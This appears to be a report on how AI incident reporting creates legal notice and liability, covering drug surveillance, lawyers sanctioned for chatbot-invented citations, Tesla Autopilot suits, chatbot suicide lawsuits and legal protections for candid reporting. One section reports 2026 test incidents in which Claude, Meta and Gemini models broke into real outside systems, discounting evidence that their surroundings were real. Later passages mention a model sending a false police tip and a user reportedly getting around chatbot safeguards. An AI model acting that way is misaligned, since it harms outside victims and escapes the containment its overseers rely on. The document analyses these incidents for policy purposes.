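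### Rofecoxib and the harms that reports miss

Spontaneous reporting works best when the harm is rare and strange. McBride could notice thalidomide's effect because the drug made malformations about 13 times as common. Most doctors would not notice that a drug causes a few more heart attacks.

The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) went on sale in 1999, and more than 80 million people took it. In June 2000 the FDA received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen, an older painkiller. Researchers at first thought the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. The label carried a warning from April 2002. In September 2004 a second trial, which compared rofecoxib with a placebo, confirmed the danger, and the manufacturer withdrew the drug.

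Suppose a family doctor had 100 elderly patients on rofecoxib, three of whom would have a heart attack each year even without the drug. By one estimate from British patients, the drug raised the risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure by 18%. If the same increase applied to heart attacks alone, the doctor would see about one extra case every two years. Nothing about that patient would suggest a side effect, so the doctor would have no reason to file a report. The same goes for the extra tumours that scan-reading software misses as it loses accuracy.

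Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, checked when a warning signal would have appeared in the World Health Organization's international collection of reports. They used a more cautious measure related to the PRR that allows for small numbers. The measure did not cross the usual threshold until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug had been withdrawn. Reports then rose sharply. Of the 2,422 reported heart attacks, 93% had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them only after the warnings and publicity.

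The international reports may have included more heart attacks than this suggests. Patadia and colleagues list only a few search terms, such as "acute myocardial infarction", and could have missed heart attacks filed under a plainer name. American doctors reported some early cases, but *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that after the first trial's publication the number of reports from doctors stayed flat while the number from lawyers grew substantially. A rising count in 2001 would have shown that lawyers were interested in rofecoxib, not that the drug was dangerous.

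### What active surveillance adds

Routine medical records might have revealed rofecoxib's danger much sooner. Patadia and colleagues also looked at European health records covering 30 million people. Those records showed a strong link between rofecoxib and heart attacks by the third quarter of 2000, four years before the reports did.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues repeated the exercise with records from British family doctors. When they compared current users with past users, the drug appeared to raise the risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure by 18%, and the link became clear after the drug had been on the market for three years. When they compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, the apparent increase was 83%, and it showed up after two years. The second method can exaggerate the risk of a new drug because, as more people start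 taking it, patients become more likely to be on it in later months whatever its effects.

Both studies also had the advantage of hindsight, since the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. In 2000, someone who tested every drug against every disease would have found many links, most of them probably due to chance.

The FDA created such a system, Sentinel, in 2008, after Congress required it to. Duke University (2020) describes Sentinel as a complement to reports that arrive late, vary in quality and miss most cases. By 2016 it could draw on medical and pharmacy records for 178 million insured people. FDA staff can use it to count how many people took a drug and how many of them later had a heart attack, and newspaper stories barely affect either number. It helps little with harms that never lead to a medical bill.

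Despite its size, Sentinel had a limited record up to 2021. Dhodapkar and colleagues found relevant public Sentinel assessments for only four of the 76 resolved signals from 2014 and 2015, and none of these assessments supported the FDA's action. Four cases are too few to judge the system by, but the finding means that the FDA was still relying mainly on reports.

Records can also show whether removing a drug helped. *The Tell-Tale Heart* tracked admissions at two Boston hospitals from 1997 to 2006. Heart attacks rose to an unusual level in January 2000, eight months after rofecoxib went on sale, and the excess disappeared within a month of the drug's withdrawal. Data from two hospitals in one city cannot prove that the drug caused the whole rise, but this is some of the best evidence that withdrawing a drug can reduce injuries.

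### Why drugs have done better than devices

Drug side-effect reporting has done better than AI incident reporting at the stage after a report arrives. Both systems miss most of the harm. No study has compared them directly, but several differences probably explain drug reporting's advantage.

Drugs are easier to study than devices because every tablet of a given dose is nearly identical, so reports from different places concern the same product. A duodenoscope's effect on a patient depends partly on who cleaned it. Prescriptions also leave a record of who took which drug and when. The FDA has a device programme called NEST that resembles Sentinel, but *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management* describes the agency's surveillance programmes as being at varying levels of maturity.

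Drug side-effect reports are more uniform than device reports. Analysts can use a standard medical dictionary to search millions of drug reports for a side effect, but the standard names for devices do not identify which ones use AI.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the FDA must publish its potential drug signals and what it decided about each one. This let Dhodapkar and colleagues trace 603 signals to their outcomes, which nobody could have done for device reports in the 1990s. Doctors usually learn of the decision through a label change, as the court assumed in *Wyeth*, so they do not have to search the reports themselves.

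The supplier of an AI scribe can count the appointments it has recorded more precisely than anyone can count the tablets patients swallow. But AI scribes have no equivalent of a drug label where one clinic can read about wrong doses recorded at another.

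## Cases in which earlier AI failures counted as notice

Lawyers who use chatbots can read about one another's errors more easily than clinics that use AI scribes can. When a judge catches a lawyer citing a case that a chatbot invented, the judge often publishes a decision, which other lawyers, their regulators and the press read. Legal practice is therefore where earlier AI failures are most likely to have raised the standard of care.

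### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury on a flight. In March 2023 his lawyers filed a document citing several cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers could not find the full text of one of them, *Varghese*, when he searched for it, but he relied on it anyway. He testified that he had assumed ChatGPT was finding the cases somewhere and "just never thought it could be made up".

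In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel punished Mata's lawyers for what they did after they had actual notice of a problem, not for failing to foresee that a chatbot would invent cases. Avianca's lawyers gave them that notice in mid-March, when they wrote that they could not find most of the cited cases. Castel ordered copies in April, but Mata's lawyers sent him excerpts that ChatGPT had also written, and did not begin to admit the truth until late May. He wrote that if they had owned up promptly, the record "would look quite different". In June 2023 he imposed a single penalty of $5,000, for which the two lawyers and their firm were jointly liable.

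Two years later, judges in England had many earlier failures to draw on. A trainee barrister had cited five cases that did not exist in a claim against a London council over emergency housing. In a second matter, a solicitor had filed legal research by his client, who was suing a bank for £89.4 million. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist, and one of the invented decisions was attributed to the judge hearing the application.

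Dame Victoria Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, wrote that the risks of using AI for legal research "are now well known". She listed the warnings that lawyers had received. The barristers' regulator had published a blog post about *Mata* in October 2023, less than four months after Castel's decision. The solicitors' regulator warned about invented content that November, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, did so in January 2024. An appendix summarised earlier cases from England and the United States. (It gave the penalty in *Mata* as $5,000 for each lawyer and for the firm, so even a judge's summary of an incident can contain an error.)

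An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay the council £2,000 each. Sharp referred the barrister and both solicitors to their regulators. She decided against contempt proceedings, although she thought the barrister's conduct met the threshold. Nobody proved the barrister had used AI, and she denied it.

By 2025, American judges were rejecting ignorance as an excuse. In *In re Martin*, a bankruptcy case in Illinois that year, a lawyer asked the court not to punish him, partly because he had not known that AI could invent citations. The judge replied that any lawyer should have known of the danger by then, and that ignorance would not have excused him anyway. *In re Troylond USA* (2026), another bankruptcy ruling, follows that reasoning.

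The Fifth Circuit took the same view on 18 February 2026. A lawyer had filed a brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, pointed to news stories, training courses, scholarly articles and judges' warnings. If ignorance had ever been an excuse, she wrote, "it is certainly no longer so". To show how common the problem was, she cited a public database listing 239 cases involving American lawyers. The AI Incident Database now has an entry on *Fletcher*.

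### What publicity added to an existing duty

Lawyers had to check their citations long before ChatGPT existed, so these rulings may not show a public record raising the standard of care. Sharp compared a lawyer who relies on AI to one who relies on a trainee's work or an internet search, and said the responsibility was the same. The Fifth Circuit considered a special rule on AI in 2024 and dropped it because the existing rules already required accurate filings. In another 2026 case, *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit wrote that the duty to verify applies "no matter the tools attorneys use", according to AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle*.

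The Hand formula leads to the same conclusion. Looking up a case takes a minute or two on a free website, so the check is worth making even if an invented citation is very unlikely. Even a lawyer who had never heard of *Mata* would have been careless to cite a case without opening it.

The statements about publicity also affected these rulings less than they appear to. Of these lawyers, only the one in *Martin* asked for leniency on the ground that he had not known the risk, and the judge had a second reason for refusing. The lawyer in *Fletcher* left AI out of her first explanation, then claimed to have used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The barrister in *Ayinde* said she knew AI was unreliable.

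The penalties depend much more on how lawyers behave after getting caught than on publicity about earlier failures. They did not rise as the failures accumulated, as they should have if publicity were driving them.

| Ruling | Main sanction | What counted most against the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata*, June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | Standing by the invented cases after warnings |
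| *Ayinde*, June 2025 | Referral to the regulator, after an earlier £2,000 costs order | No coherent explanation |
| *Flycatcher*, February 2026 | Judgment against the lawyer's client | More false citations after court orders |
| *Fletcher*, February 2026 | $2,500 | Evasive answers |
| Ohio Supreme Court, November 2026 | Indefinite suspension | Dishonesty, and neglect of other clients |

Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed a lighter penalty in *Fletcher* if the lawyer had been frank. In the Ohio case, a federal judge asked a Cleveland lawyer for copies of four cases that did not exist. The lawyer sent 1,395 pages of other cases and admitted the truth only when the judge questioned her at a hearing. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) explains that she had also harmed other clients in ways unrelated to AI. Her suspension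 is therefore a poor guide to the penalty for invented citations alone.

Other 2026 rulings were milder. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third was local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, which the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog describes as a "smorgasbord of misconduct", the Sixth Circuit punished two Tennessee lawyers over more than two dozen faulty citations.

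Publicity made the excuse offered in *Mata* much harder to believe. A lawyer who claimed in 2026 to have believed that chatbots could not invent cases would have to explain how they had missed three years of warnings, and a judge would be quicker to suspect bad faith.

It also raised what courts expect of the organisations lawyers work for. Because lawyers kept filing invented cases despite the published guidance, Sharp concluded that guidance alone was not enough. She called on heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures to ensure their lawyers check AI research, and warned that judges would ask in future cases whether they had. She did not find that any firm had already breached such a duty.

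Sharp's treatment of the solicitor at the law centre was closer to an ordinary finding on notice. The centre, an overstretched charity, had never checked the citations its barristers supplied. She mainly criticised what he did after the council's lawyer wrote that the cases could not be found. That letter had "put [him] on notice", and he responded by approving an email that treated the problem as a few citation errors.

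All these rulings concern professional discipline or costs, not compensation for an injured client. The earlier costs decision in the housing case comes closest to a negligence ruling, because the judge said it would have been negligent to use AI without checking the result. *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* could lead to a more direct test. Judge Failla entered judgment against a client whose lawyer kept filing false citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that the client could now sue the lawyer for malpractice. The client would have little trouble proving carelessness, with or without the earlier cases, but would find it harder to prove that it could have won with an honest brief.

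Claims against most deployers would have to rely more on earlier incidents. No long-standing rule requires a retailer to check every sentence on its website against an authoritative source. The pharmacy chain's customer can argue that pharmacists have always had to look out for dangerous combinations of medicines, which is a fairly good parallel. But the chain can respond that lawyers' own regulators and judges sent them warnings about AI, so lawyers did not have to search for them.

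### What Charlotin's database counts

The database that Elrod cited belongs to Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. He started it in April 2025 after noticing while teaching how little data there was on AI errors in court. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI system invented, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. Because a judge has usually examined each incident, the entries are much better evidence than most press reports. The database leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge chose not to write about. It covers the United States best because court records there are easier to obtain.

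Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Elrod was right to exclude them, since they show little about what lawyers should know. She used the database to show the size of a problem that lawyers had already heard about from other sources, not to suggest that they should have been reading the database.

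Elrod also wrote that the problem was getting worse, but recorded cases fell over the rest of the year. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth quarter, though some decisions may not have reached him yet. He attributes the fall mostly to better AI tools, and he thinks the total is small, all things considered.

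The error rate may have fallen more steeply than the number of cases, because more lawyers are using AI. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer of 2026 said they used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But nobody knows how many court filings AI helped to write. The errors are also changing. Elrod noted that they are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to spot than cases that do not exist. A lawyer now has to read the quoted passage as well as check that the case exists, which is the most useful lesson a careful firm could take from the record and one that a count of cases would not reveal.

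The record can also show that earlier failures were similar enough to count as notice. Warnings about ChatGPT, for example, can apply to specialist research tools that look up real cases before answering. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that leading tools of this kind still produced false material in 17% to 33% of answers. Newer versions may well do better, but a firm that had seen those figures could not assume that paying for a specialist product had removed the risk.

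Publicity has not ended the problem in Britain either. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a barrister's tracker reached 100 suspected or confirmed cases on 28 October 2026, more than a year after *Ayinde*.

### Tesla's Autopilot

Two Florida lawsuits over deaths involving Tesla's Autopilot raise the question of notice. Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. Both lawsuits involve the same history and concern what Tesla knew as the developer.

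In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove under a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect. That September the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, recommended that carmakers stop drivers from using such systems in conditions they were not designed for. People suing Tesla could therefore cite the board's recommendation, although Tesla could cite the outcome of NHTSA's investigation in its defence.

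Jeremy Banner died in March 2019, also in Florida, when his Tesla drove under a truck crossing his path. The trial judge let his family seek punitive damages, finding the crash strikingly similar to Brown's and concluding that Tesla could have known that Autopilot had trouble with cross traffic. In *Tesla, Inc. v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeal court reversed. It did not think the evidence, including the earlier crash, could support a finding of gross negligence, and it gave weight to Tesla's compliance with industry and regulatory standards and its warnings that drivers must stay alert.

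*Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. A driver using Autopilot reached for a phone he had dropped, and his car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The plaintiffs argued that earlier crashes and the National Transportation Safety Board's recommendation had shown Tesla that inattentive drivers would use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. Judge Bloom, of the federal court in Miami, ruled before trial that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life.

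In August 2025 the jury held Tesla one-third responsible and the driver two-thirds. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

The two results can be reconciled. The appeal judges in *Banner* decided only whether the family had enough evidence to seek punitive damages, which require much worse conduct than carelessness. They did not hold that Brown's death was irrelevant to whether Tesla should have foreseen another crash. In *Benavides*, Bloom held that the plaintiffs' evidence was strong enough for a jury to consider, and the jury sided with them. But that verdict does not bind other courts, and because jurors do not give reasons, nobody can say how much the earlier crashes contributed to it.

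The main disagreement is over what a regulator's decision not to act proves. NHTSA's 2017 finding of no defect was fair evidence that Tesla was not then consciously disregarding a known danger. It was much weaker evidence that Autopilot was safe, and it could not cover later crashes. As in *Wyeth v. Levine*, a company may have to reconsider old incidents when new ones occur.

Neither lawsuit shows what a deployer should have known. Suppose a delivery company had given its drivers Teslas in 2019 and encouraged them to use Autopilot. Brown's death had been national news, so the company could hardly have called a crash with a crossing truck unforeseeable. Although it could not have redesigned the software, it could have told its drivers, at little expense, to use Autopilot only on motorways.

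### Chatbots and self-harm

The lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have produced more allegations than rulings. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with fictional characters on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, she alleges that the defendants had known for years that people could form harmful attachments to humanlike chatbots. She also alleges that Google had decided that an earlier chatbot, which the founders had worked on there, was too risky to release.

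In May 2025, Judge Conway of the federal court in Orlando let most of the claims continue, including negligence. She treated Character.AI as a product for some purposes and was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's words were protected speech. But she assumed the allegations were true, so she did not decide whether anyone had received or ignored a warning. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left that question undecided.

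The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company's own monitoring software flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, and that nobody ended the conversations or alerted his family. They also allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model sooner. OpenAI denies responsibility. It has argued that Adam got around its safeguards in breach of its terms, and that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times.

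If the allegation about the flags is true, the flags are much stronger evidence of notice than anything in a public database, because they concern the same product, user and danger, and OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT. The closest earlier case is *Jenkins*, in which the apartment complex's own log listed the crimes. OpenAI could reply that software had raised the flags and no employee had read them. A court would then have to decide whether a company is careless if it builds a system to flag danger but has nobody read the flags. OpenAI would have difficulty defending that practice, though with hundreds of millions of users it could reasonably say that its staff cannot read every flagged message.

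Garcia's lawsuit was a kind of public incident report, and it had been national news for almost six months when Adam Raine died. Under the reasoning in *Benedi*, it could have put OpenAI on notice even if Garcia's claims were wrong. A general assistant and a service built around fictional characters both hold long, personal conversations with teenagers, though OpenAI could say that the two products differ.

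Earlier incidents also put deployers on notice. A school that gave its pupils a companion chatbot in 2025 should have known that some parents blamed such products for their children's deaths. Whether or not Garcia was right, the school should have asked the supplier what happens when a child mentions suicide, tested the answer, and made sure that an adult would hear about it.

### When AI models under test entered real systems

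The events of July to September 2026 test how quickly experts can be put on notice. AI companies measure how well their models can attack computer systems by giving them practice targets. These targets should be isolated from the internet so that a successful attack harms no one outside the test.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. In August, CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar event. In September, The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked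 three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Google had also confirmed one.

A careful organisation running similar tests should have checked its own set-up after the first disclosure, on 30 July. Under the five factors from *Timberwalk*, one incident would usually be too few to count as notice. But this incident was recent and very similar, and the few organisations that run such tests follow one another's work. They are experts, so a court would expect them to learn of a failure like this within days. It would not matter that the first report concerned another company's model, because the fault lay largely in how the testers had connected the model.

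The check was also cheap. Suppose two engineers could confirm in a day, at a total cost of $2,000, that a test cannot reach the internet, and that a break-in would cause $1 million of damage. The check is worth making if it has more than a 1 in 500 chance of preventing a break-in. After 30 July, a tester who had not checked could not confidently put the chance below that.

In early August, an organisation that waited might have argued that Anthropic had made an unusual mistake. That argument became very weak after Meta's confirmation and hopeless after Google's. The later disclosures also justified more expensive precautions, such as hiring outsiders to inspect the test environment or having a person watch each test and stop it if necessary.

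A court would need the date of each test, not just the date of each announcement, to decide whether Meta or Google ignored Anthropic's warning. A company may disclose an event weeks or months after it happened, and news that came out on 30 July could not have prevented an earlier break-in. Some companies may have found old incidents because Anthropic's disclosure led them to look.

Like the lawyers, the testers arguably owed this precaution before anyone else had failed. An organisation that asks a model to break into computers should make sure the model can reach only the practice ones, and a victim could call it careless not to have checked in June. The first disclosure added evidence that telling a model it is in a simulation does not keep outsiders safe, so a tester who relied on that instruction might have had an excuse in June but not in August.

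## Whether liability discourages reporting and what legal protection achieves

When Anthropic began disclosing on 30 July that its models had broken into outside systems during tests, it warned everyone else who ran such tests. It also gave anyone who might sue Anthropic a dated record of what the company knew. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. A plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor might value those details as much as a safety engineer would, which makes companies less willing to write reports that prove what they knew.

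### Why companies avoid written records

McGregor built the AI Incident Database hoping that companies and governments would add their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened as hoped, and largely blames liability. A company's list of AI incidents is a list of harms that people might sue over. American courts usually make each side in a lawsuit hand over relevant documents, so an honest account of what went wrong may end up with the plaintiff's lawyers. McGregor points to a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending.

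Many companies record user complaints, bug reports and flaws in their models, which McGregor calls "incident analogues". The milder name gives companies little legal protection, because ordinary customer complaints were enough to suggest what Yamaha knew.

McGregor also advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. Under American law, much of what a company tells its lawyers when seeking legal advice is confidential, but the underlying facts are not. Suppose the developer in the pharmacy example wrote a rule in March that its model must not answer questions about blood thinners, but did not apply it until June. A customer injured in May could ask why the developer had written the rule.

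Ramakrishnan argues more generally that the prospect of lawsuits adds to the commercial reasons companies already have not to look for faults in their products. A test result can help prove that a product causes injuries and that the company knew, which may lead to punitive damages. Regulators can demand tests and disclosure from makers of cars and chemicals, but AI developers have had much less to fear from regulators. AI developers also employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so if they do not investigate a risk, perhaps nobody will.

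Making developers pay for every injury, careless or not, would not remove this incentive. Juries could still award higher damages against a company that had known of the danger, and evidence that a model causes injuries would cost the company even more. Ramakrishnan describes a developer choosing between offering a model through its own servers and publishing the model for anyone to download. The servers would keep logs that might later show that the model had helped a hacker. Publishing the model would leave less evidence, so fear of lawsuits may push the developer towards the more dangerous choice. Under negligence law, at least, the developer would have to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury would call the choice careless.

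These are arguments from incentives, and nobody has measured how many AI incidents go unreported because of them. Recent events are consistent with the arguments but don't prove them. The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) notes that AI companies often disclosed their models' break-ins weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. But some delays happen because the company is slow to detect the incident. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect it until late September, and told the police in early October. Some companies also evidently think openness is worth the legal risk. Anthropic told the US government that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications, without waiting for anyone else to expose it.

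Lawsuits also reveal information, because a plaintiff who has to prove carelessness has good reason to find out how the company tested its product and who objected to releasing it. Ramakrishnan cites research showing that private lawsuits have helped start car recalls, and the Raine family's lawsuit made public detailed allegations about OpenAI's safety testing. Abolishing liability to encourage reports could easily keep more information hidden than the extra reports would reveal.

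### How far constructive notice corrects the problem

Constructive notice gives companies less reason to stay ignorant, because a company gains little by refusing to read about a hazard that a careful company would have read about. It works much better for hazards that others have published than for those that only one company could discover.

Suppose the supplier of the AI scribe suspects that the scribe confuses two drugs. Patients already injured by the fault have claims worth $5 million. If nothing changes, the fault will injure more patients, whose claims will be worth $2 million. An investigation would find the fault in time to prevent those later injuries. It could also show that the scribe caused the earlier injuries and that an ordinary test would have revealed the fault, but not what the supplier knew before those injuries. For simplicity, suppose this evidence would be enough for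 all the earlier patients to win.

| Who could find the fault | Patients' chance of winning without an investigation | Supplier's expected liability if it does not investigate | If it investigates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other clinics have published it | 80% | $5.6 million | $5 million |
| Only the supplier | 10% | $0.7 million | $5 million |

Staying ignorant costs the supplier an extra $600,000 if other clinics have published the fault, but saves it $4.3 million if only the supplier could find it. With these figures, the supplier gains financially from investigating only if the patients would have at least a 71% chance of winning if it didn't investigate.

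In principle, *Borel* also covers the unpublished fault, because a manufacturer must test its own product. But the patients would have to show what a test that nobody ran would have found, and the supplier has the software and the recordings. Courts sometimes help by relaxing the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong, as Ramakrishnan describes. They can also penalise a company that destroys records when it expects a lawsuit. Penalising a company that never kept records is harder, unless a rule required it to keep them.

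Other deployers can see most of the hazards that a deployer faces, so constructive notice should work better against the pharmacy chain than against the developer. The main exception is hazards that appear only in the chain's own conversation logs. Even when a hazard has been published, a company still benefits somewhat from not knowing about it, because actual knowledge can lead to punitive damages or, as it did for Courtaulds and Pretty Polly, an earlier deadline for acting.

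Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer that lost a lawsuit pay extra damages if it had not disclosed the incident or had not taken reasonable steps to discover it. For the fault that only the supplier could find, the extra damages would have to be about $43 million before an investigation paid for itself, because the supplier would expect to lose only one time in ten. Few legislatures would approve a penalty six times the cost of the injuries. Ramakrishnan doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks before anyone is hurt, with independent checks.

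### Four laws that protect reports

A legislature can also make candour cheaper. American law does this for aviation, hospitals and roads, in four different ways.

| | What the law protects | Against whom | What an injured person can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | The reporter's identity, and relief from fines and suspensions | The aviation regulator | The anonymised reports, witnesses and the airline's own records |
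| National Transportation Safety Board reports | The board's report on an accident | People suing over that accident | Investigators' factual findings, witnesses and private experts |
| Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Analyses and reports that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations | Most courts and regulators | Medical records, and records the hospital had to keep anyway |
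| Federal road-hazard law | Data that road agencies gather for federal safety programmes | People suing over an accident at a listed place | The same facts from another source, such as the police |

The first scheme followed a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain on the same approach. They told United, which warned its own pilots but not those of other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme in 1975. Pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so in 1976 NASA began receiving the reports instead.

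NASA removes the reporter's name and returns the part of the form that shows it. If the FAA learns of a pilot's mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. According to TinyFish, a software company that has compared this scheme with an AI one, the protection excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Passengers can still sue an airline. Anyone can search the anonymised reports, so an airline can learn of a hazard from a rival's pilot without learning which pilot reported it.

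Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent in more than two million reports. Some evidence suggests that immunity encourages reporting. In 1968 the FAA stopped punishing pilots who reported near collisions, and reports rose sharply, then fell when the immunity ended a few years later. The effect on safety is much harder to isolate, because aircraft, radar and training all improved over the same decades. The reports also cannot show how common a hazard is, since pilots have most reason to report the mistakes for which the FAA might punish them.

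The National Transportation Safety Board's reports are a different case, because the board writes them after accidents that everyone knows about. Federal law forbids using any part of a report in a suit for damages over a matter the report mentions. The law's main purpose was to keep a government board from deciding lawsuits in place of juries. It also lets an airline help the investigators without worrying that a jury will hear the board's conclusion about the cause. The board's regulations still let plaintiffs use the investigators' separate factual reports and let investigators testify about what they saw.

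As worded, the ban does not seem to cover a lawsuit over a later accident that the report does not mention, which is the kind of lawsuit in which notice matters. The Benavides plaintiffs, for instance, relied on the recommendation the board had made after Joshua Brown's death. A version of the ban has existed since the 1930s, so no one can usefully compare investigations before and after it.

### Hospitals and the limits of secrecy

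The 2005 patient safety law gives much broader protection. Hospitals can send accounts of their mistakes to patient safety organisations, which are listed by the health department and analyse errors from many hospitals. A patient's lawyer cannot obtain this material or use it as evidence, and in most cases neither can a regulator. There are narrow exceptions, such as some criminal cases. The law does not protect the patient's medical record or other original records, and a hospital cannot make a document secret just by sending a copy to one of these organisations.

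The boundary has caused much litigation. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a woman who had suffered a serious neurological injury asked the hospital for records of earlier incidents. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to such records, but the hospital said the federal law protected some of them. The Florida Supreme Court ruled for the family, holding that the federal law did not protect records that state law already required. The dispute mattered because such records can show that a hospital had notice of a problem.

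The evidence on results is mostly opinion. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that about 80% of those hospitals thought the organisation's feedback had helped prevent later harm. These hospitals had chosen to join, so they may well have been more enthusiastic than others, and the survey did not count injuries.

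An earlier study by the inspector general suggests that fear of lawsuits is often not the main obstacle to reporting. Hospitals' internal reporting systems captured only about 14% of the harm that reviewers found among a sample of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. For most of the missed events, staff had not thought there was anything to report, a problem that legal protection does not solve.

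### The junction in Pierce County

The road-hazard law is the clearest example of what an injured person loses when information is legally protected. On 5 July 1996 Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at a junction in Pierce County, Washington. The federal government had already refused the county money to make the junction safer. The county applied again in April 1996, and the government approved the money three weeks after her death. Guillen sued, and wanted the county's information about earlier accidents at the junction.

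States that want money from the federal programme have to identify their dangerous roads. Congress worried that they would do this badly if each list became evidence against them, so it banned the use of the lists and the data behind them in damages suits. The ban first covered data that an agency had compiled, and Congress later extended it to data that an agency had collected. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law.

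Justice Thomas read the statute fairly narrowly. If a sheriff writes an accident report for police purposes, a plaintiff can still obtain the sheriff's copy, but not the copy that the county's road engineers collect to apply for money. In his view, Congress had not meant to leave plaintiffs worse off than if the federal programme had never existed. Someone in Guillen's position can therefore use police records to show that there had been many crashes at the junction, and argue that the county should have known it was dangerous. The plaintiff cannot use the application in which the county's own engineers treated it as dangerous. In effect, the law excludes some of the best evidence of actual notice but leaves much of the evidence of constructive notice available.

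A similar rule would change the AI scribe supplier's choice. If no court could see the supplier's investigation of the fault that only the supplier could find, the earlier patients would still have a 10% chance of winning claims worth $5 million. The supplier would therefore expect to pay $500,000 if it investigated and $700,000 if it did not. Leaving aside the cost of the investigation, it would now investigate, and the later patients would escape injury. The earlier patients would be no worse off than if the supplier had not investigated.

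But if the supplier would have investigated anyway, the rule would take an average of $4.5 million from the earlier patients and prevent nothing. The case for protection therefore depends on how many investigations would happen only with it. The Court in *Guillen* did not need that number, because it was enough that Congress could reasonably believe that protection would lead to more diligent collection of data, franker discussion and safer roads.

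### Safe harbours for AI companies

A safe harbour is a rule that shields people from some legal consequence if they meet its conditions. In September 2026, the AI policy research group GovAI recommended piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports, in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. A pilot is a sensible start given how little evidence there is from other industries, especially if it compares similar companies with and without protection. IAPS, another AI policy research group, goes further in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, proposing protection from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, IAPS also suggests that developers could pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they take part in good faith.

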